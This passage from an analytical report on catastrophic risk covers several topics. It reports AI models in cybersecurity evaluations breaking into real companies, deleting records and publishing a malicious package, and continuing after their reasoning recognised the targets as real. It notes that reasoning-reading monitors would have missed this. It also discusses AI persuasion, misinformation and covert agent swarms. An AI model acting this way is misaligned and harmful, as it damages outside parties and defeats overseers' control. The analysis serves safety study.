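The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It first found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, then a fourth in records that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. All four occurred in exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional organisation. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

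| Claude model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic found the incident in August, seven months later |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | The model's reasoning identified the company as real in all four runs, but none stopped for that reason |
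| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it, and got into a security company's database | The library's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when its reasoning concluded that the target was real |

The damage was small by the standards of ordinary cybercrime. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing, which is more worrying than the damage itself.

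In July Anthropic blamed operational failures more than the models, which had reasoned that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after showing copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the conversation. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the original model seems to have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When Anthropic edited the record to make the danger clearer, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's good behaviour may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points.

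Anthropic then recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. It is hard to know how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

An Anthropic test bears directly on Sagan's warning about backups. The company tested a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The system would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because reading the model's reasoning led it to make the same mistake as the model, concluding that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch the behaviour reliably, so a company would be unwise to rely only on monitors that read reasoning.

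Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta's model Muse Spark got into another company's systems. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which a spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found login details on public websites in the other two. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular had invented a company for the exercise without realising that a real one had the same name. Gemini stopped once it had established that the companies were real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had done no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic's reversal is a reason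 to wait for closer analysis before accepting Google's verdict.

Irregular had also run Anthropic's tests. Three competitors with separate models and staff had much the same accident because they shared a supplier. Fixing the supplier's mistakes was necessary but probably not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, where the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

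All these models were running without some of the safeguards that companies put on their public products, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are a long way from a catastrophe, but they make one step towards it easier to believe, which is that an AI agent can leave the environment its operators think it is in and do harm for days before anybody notices.

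### The outages of November 2026

After those incidents, many people suspected AI when several large computer systems failed in November. Microsoft's email and office services went down on the 11th. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded US flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and Apple and the NSA had outages on the 17th.

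There is no evidence that AI caused these failures or that they were connected. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. The failures may seem clustered partly because reporters who have just covered a global outage are more likely to write about trouble with a hotel chain's website.

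AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's case. In October AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and organisations rushed to fix them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after these fixes. If he is right, the immediate cause was a rushed fix. As AI finds more flaws, administrators will have to choose more often between leaving a known weakness open and installing a fix they have barely tested. The CrowdStrike outage shows what can happen when many organisations install a faulty update at once.

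### Laboratory accidents

An escaped germ is harder to stop than a software failure. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Alibek, the defector from Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machines without replacing it. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, so the outbreak did not spread beyond those who had breathed in the spores.

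The 1977 influenza pandemic is the closest we have to an example of a scientific accident starting a worldwide outbreak. An H1N1 virus appeared in northern China that May, reached the Soviet Union by November and then spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from about 1950. Circulating flu viruses change constantly, so this one had very probably been in a freezer since then. It mostly infected people in their mid-twenties or younger, who had never been exposed to a similar virus. A common estimate is that about 700,000 people died.

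People still disagree about who took the virus out of the freezer. Laboratories in China and the Soviet Union denied responsibility, and the World Health Organization accepted their denials at the time. In 2015 Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in the journal *mBio* that a vaccine trial gone wrong was more likely than a laboratory leak. In either case, scientists would have started a pandemic by accident. The death toll was far below even the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe because the virus was fairly mild and older people already had some immunity to it. The same mistake with a deadlier germ could have killed far more people.

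AI could make such accidents more common by helping more laboratories to do dangerous work. Competent people who get useful help from AI can still make an ordinary mistake, so a catastrophe could happen without a terrorist or a disobedient model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory working on a potential pandemic germ has a one in a thousand chance each year of starting an outbreak. With 50 laboratories, the chance of at least one outbreak in a year is about 5%. With 500, it is about 39%. The newcomers would probably be less careful, which would raise the chance further. AI could also reduce the risk at each laboratory, for instance by detecting a missing filter before a shift begins. No trial has measured either effect.

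### Will companies prevent accidents in their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary incentives to prevent most AI accidents. A company whose product hurts people loses customers, gets sued and may lose its licence. They accept that companies have often neglected safety when other people suffered the harm, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the nineteenth century. Inspections, safety standards and liability then made the companies pay for the harm, and they stopped competing by cutting corners on safety.

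Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its California permit after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business. Uber neglected safety and later sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a cause of Waymo's success. So few companies can't establish that, but the outcome is the opposite of what a race to the bottom on safety would produce.

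They also reject the usual comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and say nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents. Countries raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms its own people. Chernobyl is a partial exception, since its fallout spread across much of Europe, but the public backlash against nuclear power after such accidents supports their point about incentives.

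These incentives work only if people can tell who caused the harm. This is usually easy after a car crash but, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, much harder with social media. The 2026 break-ins were closer to social media in this respect. A company cannot sue over an intrusion it has not noticed, and Anthropic's victims found out only because Anthropic told them. The penalty may also be brief. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value within weeks of its outage, but recovered within a year.

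Narayanan and Kapoor admit two important exceptions. The benefits of winning an AI race might be so large that companies or governments ignore the usual penalties. And a company might be so dominant that its failure "might take down civilization with it" long before the market could punish it. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data everywhere. They propose preventing such concentration.

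That remedy would help with shared faults. In 2024, for example, computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working. It is less helpful against a germ or an AI agent that can copy itself, since one careless organisation among many would be enough to release it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the escaped agent as a separate problem and consider it speculative. They argue that a system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that most of the risk comes from deploying AI rather than developing it. The break-ins of 2026 count against both arguments, because companies were still testing the models, and the harm came from the tests that were supposed to show whether the models could be trusted.

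### Which accidents should change minds

A decade without a catastrophic AI accident would be weak evidence of how large the risk is. The chance of such a decade would be about 90% if the true risk were 1% a year, and about 99% if it were 0.1% a year. Because these chances are so close, most of the evidence has to come from smaller accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor should become much more worried if an agent copied itself onto other organisations' computers and kept running for weeks after its developer had tried to shut it down. That would show that defences outside the model could not contain it. Their economic argument would be weaker if a company gained customers after a series of serious accidents, particularly if its competitors then dropped their precautions.

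People who expect cascades should worry less if a widely used model failed badly and the damage stayed local. For example, a faulty update might make a leading model give dangerous instructions to hospitals and power companies, but automatic limits might block most of those instructions while customers switched to another supplier within hours. This would show that the systems were less tightly coupled than they had seemed. Sagan's close calls also ended well, however, so the evidence would be weaker if the limits had worked only because somebody on duty made a lucky guess.

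## Does AI-generated misinformation change what people believe and do?

A false story does harm only if people see it, believe it and do something they would not otherwise have done. Warnings about AI often go straight from how easily people can now make fakes to what voters or soldiers will do. Suppose a fake video is available to a million people. If 10% of them watch it, 10% of the viewers believe it and 10% of the believers act on it, 1,000 people act. Ten more videos will add little to that number if the same 100,000 people watch them all.

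### Fakes have become cheap to make

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, began counting ads made with AI during the campaign for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Its researchers follow news reports, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and watch for signs of AI in the ads they already monitor. The totals rose quickly:

| When | Ads found | Money spent on them |
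|---|---|---|
| 2024 elections | not reported | under $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |
| After the vote | not reported | $187 million |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the September figures from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October count and the comparison with 2024 come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The post-election total comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

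These figures are probably too low, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose that they used AI, and many uses leave no trace. They also include ads that are not false, since the researchers count any ad that AI generated or enhanced. Some of the ads were deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of people doing or saying things they never did. PolitiFact describes one from the Texas Senate race, in which a lifelike copy of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, calls Jesus "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. In September, 69% of the ads on Wesleyan's list had no disclaimer about AI. Republican candidates and groups had paid for 80% of them.

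Foreign governments use the same tools. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 invented news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), they had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write copy convincing enough that legitimate outlets published it. This was cleverer than flooding the internet with fake websites, because real newspapers already have readers and a reputation. But we can't tell from the number of stories how many people read them. State propaganda institutions were also among the users whose operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

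The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute at New York University where Ahmed works, tested popular AI tools between February and August. Its researchers put false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud to six chatbots, and all six declined to endorse them, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked for deceptive images, video or audio produced something convincing, such as a picture of a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes, including their own. When the researchers repeated some of the tests in October, ChatGPT now answered with cartoons, while Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures.

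### Attention is harder to get

AI-generated content can make up much of what is uploaded to a platform but little of what people consume. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, yet these tracks made up only 1–3% of streams. That share overstates their audience, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer also labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the gap depends on the platform's choices as well as listeners' preferences. A social network that recommended AI-generated posts could produce a very different result.

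In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that AI-generated misinformation is unlikely to have much effect. They think demand limits how much misinformation people consume, since anyone who wants false stories can already find more than they can read, and most other people get their news from outlets they know. They also doubt that better fakes will be much more convincing, because liars can already put false captions on genuine photographs and readers judge a story largely by who published it. They add that tailoring messages to each reader requires detailed personal data and has had small effects in most studies.

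Research on earlier elections suggests that a small group of people sees most of the fake news. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found in *Science* in 2019 that 1% of the American Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sites during the 2016 campaign. If these few people are already committed partisans, showing them twice as many false stories may do little to change what they believe or do.

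The 2024 elections were the first large test of AI-generated misinformation. Before them, sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact, and experts warned of deepfakes showing candidates saying things they had never said. In January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a cloned voice of President Biden to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. But Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European Parliament elections. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 election deepfakes collected by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

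Simon and Altay reviewed this record in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that the predicted wave of AI deception had not changed election results. That is a fair reading of 2024, but the tools have since improved and campaigns have started to pay for them. The argument that misinformation mainly reaches people who seek it out also doesn't apply to television ads, which can show deepfakes to viewers who would never look for them.

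Spending on all political advertising for the cycle had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The $187 million spent on known AI ads was less than 3% of that. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have bought the same airtime for other attack ads, so AI's effect depends on how much more an AI ad persuades or misleads than the ad it replaced.

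Chatbots reach fewer voters than ads do, though this is changing. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election. Most people asked for facts, such as the date of the vote, much more often than for advice on whom to support. Many others get AI answers without asking for them. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (Xinhua, 2026) cites a survey by an American political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of respondents had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

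Those answers can mislead people even when nobody intends it. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that AI answers about who could vote, and when, where and how to do it, were generally about 92% to 95% accurate, but less accurate when people asked in Spanish. If 8% of American adults each asked one such question, more than a million of them would get a wrong answer. Most would probably discover the mistake or vote anyway, but some could miss a deadline.

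### Conversations with AI can change minds

The best evidence that AI changes beliefs comes from two groups of experiments published in December 2025. In *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved ratings by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start.

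The gains in persuasiveness came mostly from training a model to persuade and from telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The persuasion training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, so a company's restrictions on its own chatbot would not stop somebody with modest resources from building a persuasive one.

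When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. That is a lot for a conversation of about ten minutes, but a campaign would still have to repeat the conversation or hold it just before the vote.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with roughly 20% across the whole study. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make facts up did no better than one told to use real information. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones. A campaign could therefore spread misinformation unintentionally, just by choosing whichever chatbot won over the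 most voters.

Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Nature*, tested whether talking to AI models changed people's views of candidates in real elections, with 2,306 Americans in 2024 and about 3,600 Canadians and Poles in 2025. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is small, but roughly four times the measured effect of video ads in the two previous presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, the models moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, as in Hackenburg's study. In all three countries, those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

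AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds. They reported in *Science* in 2024 that belief fell by about 20% and was still down two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The result surprised many researchers, who had thought conspiracy believers were largely immune to evidence.

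In January 2026, however, Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o was as good at strengthening belief in a conspiracy theory as at weakening it, in an experiment with 2,724 people who were unsure about one. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a later conversation that corrected the falsehoods reversed their effect on belief. Truth therefore has some advantage, but only if the people who run the model want it to be accurate or somebody later corrects the falsehoods.

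All these participants had agreed to talk to an AI and were paid for it. A campaign can't pay every voter for ten minutes of attention, and most people who dislike a candidate will close the chat window. Campaigns are trying to have conversations more like those in the experiments. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative said that AI agents may soon telephone voters to persuade them, but it is unknown how many people would stay on the line.

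Limited demand for misinformation gives little protection against manipulation by the owner of a popular chatbot. More than a billion people already use AI, and those who came for help with homework or a recipe would receive political messages too. Grok's digressions about South African politics were so clumsy that users noticed within hours. A company or government that shifted a model's answers slightly, and only on a few subjects, would be much harder to catch.

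### From belief to action

People often change their opinions without changing what they do. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. By election day, most voters have known for months which party they prefer. Gregory Eady and colleagues found no measurable link between exposure to Russian propaganda accounts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in people's attitudes or voting. About 70% of that exposure was concentrated among 1% of users.

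A rough calculation with generous assumptions puts the average shift chatbots would cause across the electorate at about 0.12 points on a 100-point scale. It assumes that the 8% of adults who asked chatbots about the 2026 election all spoke to one that argued for the other side, that each moved by 3.9 points, and that 40% of the effect lasted until they voted. A shift of that size could decide an extremely close election, which would be serious, but democracies have survived disputed and even stolen elections.

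The evidence that misinformation affects behaviour is stronger for health decisions. In September 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines to thousands of people in Britain and the United States. The share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine fell by about six percentage points in both countries, compared with people who saw accurate information. The study measured people's intentions soon after they saw the claims, not whether they later got vaccinated.

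Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined such experiments with data on what Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. In *Science* in 2024, they estimated that posts fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points, because so few people saw them. Unflagged posts that raised doubts about vaccines lowered it by about 2.3 points, some 46 times as much. The most viewed of these was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, which gave many readers the impression that the vaccine had killed him.

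That finding supports the sceptics' view that outright fakes reach few people, but it also means that misleading people at scale doesn't require fakes. An AI that picked out the most frightening true stories and rewrote them for each local audience could do more damage than one that invented stories, and a system designed to detect falsehoods wouldn't flag them.

The worst cases happened without AI. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station urged Hutu listeners to kill their Tutsi neighbours. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with and without good reception and estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of the participation in the violence, or some 51,000 participants. Other researchers dispute the estimate. If it is roughly right, propaganda can help cause mass killing, although in Rwanda militias, local officials and the army also took part. The station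 also had a large regular audience and powerful people who backed its message, which most makers of deepfakes lack.

Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center sees something similar in the United States, on a much smaller scale. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that the president repeats many of the falsehoods. The president can reach a large audience without AI. AI may help supporters illustrate a false claim, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the president's own words.

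The 2026 midterms have not yet shown whether AI-generated misinformation changes votes. The post-election spending total measures only what campaigns paid for. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome concluded that "fundamental questions remain" about AI's reliability and effectiveness, but the researchers whose findings they reported had met just before election day. A foreign operation may also have gone unnoticed, because the federal government was cooperating less with the states and with industry, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. The lack of a known AI scandal that changed the result is therefore only modest evidence that none happened.

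### Fake crowds and deniable facts

Two arguments for alarm do not depend on anyone believing a particular false story. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues made one in a January 2026 *Science* article on "malicious AI swarms". Their co-authors include Bostrom and several researchers behind the persuasion experiments. A swarm is a group of AI agents that run social media accounts with lasting identities and memories. The agents join real communities, test which messages work, and coordinate without posting identical text, so the usual methods for catching bots miss them. They would mainly make fringe opinions look popular, which could influence people because they partly judge what is true or acceptable by what others around them seem to think.

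This is a good answer to Simon, Altay and Mercier. Their argument assumes that people choose their sources, but members of a gardening group did not choose to hear from twenty invented gardeners. Some evidence suggests that agents can pass as members. In an experiment that many people condemned as unethical, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum over several months. Moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. By the researchers' own count, the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones did. However, the researchers never formally published the results, and members of that forum go there to have their opinions challenged.

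Real operations have been less impressive. In April 2025, Anthropic described an early version of a swarm, in which a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 invented people on social media and to decide when each should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have wanted steady influence rather than viral posts, so the operation may not have failed, but nobody measured whether it changed anyone's views. The *Science* article warns about what is becoming possible and doesn't measure effects either. It also proposes an international observatory to look for signs of coordination, which would produce some data.

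The other argument concerns the liar's dividend, which is what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage liars gain once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. A politician who appears in a damaging recording can call it fake, and supporters have a reason to agree. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Harris rally in Detroit, although thousands of people had attended the rally and many had filmed it.

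Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. The politicians won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before AI could make convincing video cheaply, so the video finding may no longer hold, and researchers should repeat them.

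A March 2026 Marist poll, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, found that 85% of Americans thought AI political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. Nate Persily of Stanford University told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans trust elite institutions less and less to separate truth from falsehood, and that AI makes this worse. Some suspicion is healthy, because a person who doubted every video from an unknown source would be right more often than one who trusted them all. But suspicion becomes harmful when people also reject good evidence from a competent source. Public education about deepfakes could make this worse if it teaches people only to be suspicious, and not how to recognise what is genuine.

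### Could false information bring down a civilisation?

Misinformation by itself seems very unlikely to threaten civilisation. It does not destroy power stations or spread an infection, and people who believe absurd things about politics still grow food, repair pipes and go to work. Every plausible route to such a threat involves either another danger that misinformation makes worse or the slow loss of trust in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

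A pandemic is the clearest case, because small changes in behaviour can determine whether a disease spreads. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in an unprotected population, and a vaccine prevents 90% of infections. If 78% of people take it, each case leads to about 0.9 new cases and the outbreak dies out. If misinformation reduces uptake by the six percentage points that Loomba and colleagues measured, each case leads to about 1.06 new cases and the outbreak keeps growing.

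People may have refused COVID-19 vaccines partly because the disease killed few of those it infected, but the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020 is evidence that some would ignore a much deadlier disease too. Ebola killed about two-thirds of the people known to have caught it. Yet when Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in two affected cities in September 2018, a quarter believed the outbreak wasn't real. People who believed such rumours were less willing to accept a vaccine or go to a clinic. The region had been through decades of war and had good reasons to distrust the authorities. Responders did end the epidemic, but it took them nearly two years, and they would not have that long with an engineered disease that spread through the air.

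In a crisis between nuclear powers, misinformation has to deceive only a few people, so the limits on mass persuasion matter much less. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and no conflict followed. The story fooled the minister without AI, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time.

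During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a deepfake appeared to show a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft. It had hundreds of thousands of views before users attached a correction. There is no sign that it influenced either government, since both had better information about their own aircraft than a social media video could provide. A fake may be more dangerous if it angers the public and makes it harder for leaders to back down, or if it arrives in the few minutes when a government has to decide whether it is under attack.

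The liar's dividend could also be more dangerous here than a fake. If a country launched a missile by accident, its leader would want to prove that quickly, perhaps with a recording from inside the command centre. A rival who assumed that any recording could be fake would lose one of the few reasons not to retaliate. Secure lines between governments reduce this risk if both sides trust them and have tested them beforehand.

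### Evidence that could decide it

Persuasion researchers need to test AI in real election campaigns. They could work with campaigns that already plan to use it, randomly assign some voters to receive a call or message from the AI and others to receive the usual leaflet, and then check public records to see who voted. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in turnout, they would need about 53,000 people in each group, which a national campaign could easily manage. Because ballots are secret, they would have to rely on surveys or precinct results to learn whom people chose. The messages would also have to be true, since no ethics board should let researchers deceive tens of thousands of voters. If the AI changed people's views by anything like the amounts in Hackenburg's study, and the change lasted until election day, sceptics should give up the claim that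 mass persuasion is too difficult to worry about. An effect near zero, in several countries and with current models, would suggest that the laboratory results depend on paying people to listen.

Only the platforms have the data to settle how many people see AI-generated falsehoods. They know how long each user looks at each post, and could let independent researchers measure what share of that time goes to AI content and how much of that content is misleading. If the share stayed near 1% while the supply of AI content grew tenfold, that would strongly support Simon, Altay and Mercier. The researchers would also need figures for the people who see far more AI content than most, because an average could hide their exposure.

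Neither study would provide much evidence about a catastrophe. To gather some, governments could run crisis exercises in which experienced officials receive a mix of genuine and fabricated recordings under time pressure. Organisers should count how often officials accept fake recordings and how often they reject genuine ones, because training that reduces the first error can easily increase the second. Before the next epidemic, health agencies could similarly test whether the public can tell real evacuation or vaccination notices from forged ones, and whether people follow the real ones.

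## How much should an unlikely catastrophe count?

An exercise can measure how often officials fall for a forged recording, but not the chance that one will start a nuclear war. Nobody has measured the chance of an engineered pandemic either. Governments still have to decide how much money and freedom to give up to prevent such events, and most methods begin with expected loss.

### Expected loss

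Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. By this measure, a 1% chance of losing 800 million lives is as bad as the certain loss of 8 million. Governments can use it to compare rare catastrophes with everyday dangers. For example, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, which equals the expected deaths from a catastrophe with a 0.15% chance each year of killing 800 million.

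Small yearly chances also accumulate. To use invented figures, a danger with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening within fifty years, and one with a 1% yearly chance has about a 39% chance. Over a four-year term of office, the chances are only 0.4% and 4%, so a politician who ignores these dangers will usually leave office before either happens. These calculations assume that the yearly chance stays constant, but better defences could lower it and cheaper technology could raise it.

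Expected loss doesn't account for whether society recovers. The world recovered from the influenza of 1918, which killed more than 8 million people, but it might not recover from losing 800 million. An insurer can treat one large loss like many small ones because luck averages out over thousands of customers, but humanity has only one civilisation to lose. That is a good reason to give an irreversible loss extra weight, though we can't calculate how much.

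### From capable people to successful attacks

Researchers can break the probability of a successful deliberate attack into parts. A risk-chain model multiplies the number of people capable of an attack, the share of them who try in a given year, and the share of attempts that succeed. To use invented figures, if 10,000 people are capable, 1 in 100,000 of them tries each year, and 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, the model gives 0.001 expected successes a year, about the same as the 0.1% yearly chance above.

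Toby Ord worries about the first number in the chain, the number of capable people. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he said that as biotechnology spreads, the pool that might include someone who wants to kill everybody could become "thousands or millions of times larger". But ten times as many capable people may not make the risk ten times as large. If 90,000 newcomers join the original 10,000 and are just as likely to try, but only 1 in 1,000 of their attempts succeeds, they add 0.0009 expected successes a year, which nearly doubles the risk.

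Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a more general model, in which an attacker has to complete several steps and a more powerful attacker is more likely to complete each one. They found that a biological attack, if one happened, would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly account for a larger share of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful group has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak group has a 10% chance, and there are 10,000 weak groups for every powerful one. With five steps, the powerful group accounts for about six times as many expected successes as all the weak groups together. With two steps, the weak groups account for more than a hundred times as many as the powerful one.

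Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. If someone has a 90% chance at each of three steps and a 1% chance at the fourth, AI that made the first three certain would raise the overall chance only from 0.7% to 1%, while AI that raised the fourth to 10% would multiply it by ten. So it matters a great deal whether AI helps with laboratory skill, where the trials have found little effect on novices, or only with knowledge.

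Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put estimates into a chain of this kind for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. The calculation assumes a future AI that, in a trial, raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that helps write attack plans a panel of experts finds satisfactory. The number of capable people then rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because Righetti assumes that most newcomers are less likely to try than trained biologists.

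The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year before AI passes the tests and 0.15% to 13% afterwards. Much of this uncertainty comes from factors that raise or lower both estimates together, such as how many people would want to start an epidemic. The overlap between the ranges therefore does not mean that AI might make no difference.

Righetti's central estimate is that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with 10 million at the top of the range, so even the worst case only just reaches the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000, roughly 1% of road deaths. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, the figure could reach 50,000. These are middle values, and the average would be higher, since the range for 14,000 runs up to 305,000. Even so, they describe a serious public health problem, but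 the case that AI threatens civilisation depends on much worse and less likely outcomes that this model leaves out.

### What the forecasters said

The largest attempt to put numbers on those outcomes was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at predicting events a year or two ahead, estimated the chances by 2100 of extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the experts' median estimates were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%.

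Those figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds over months of argument, though they could win cash prizes for persuading others.

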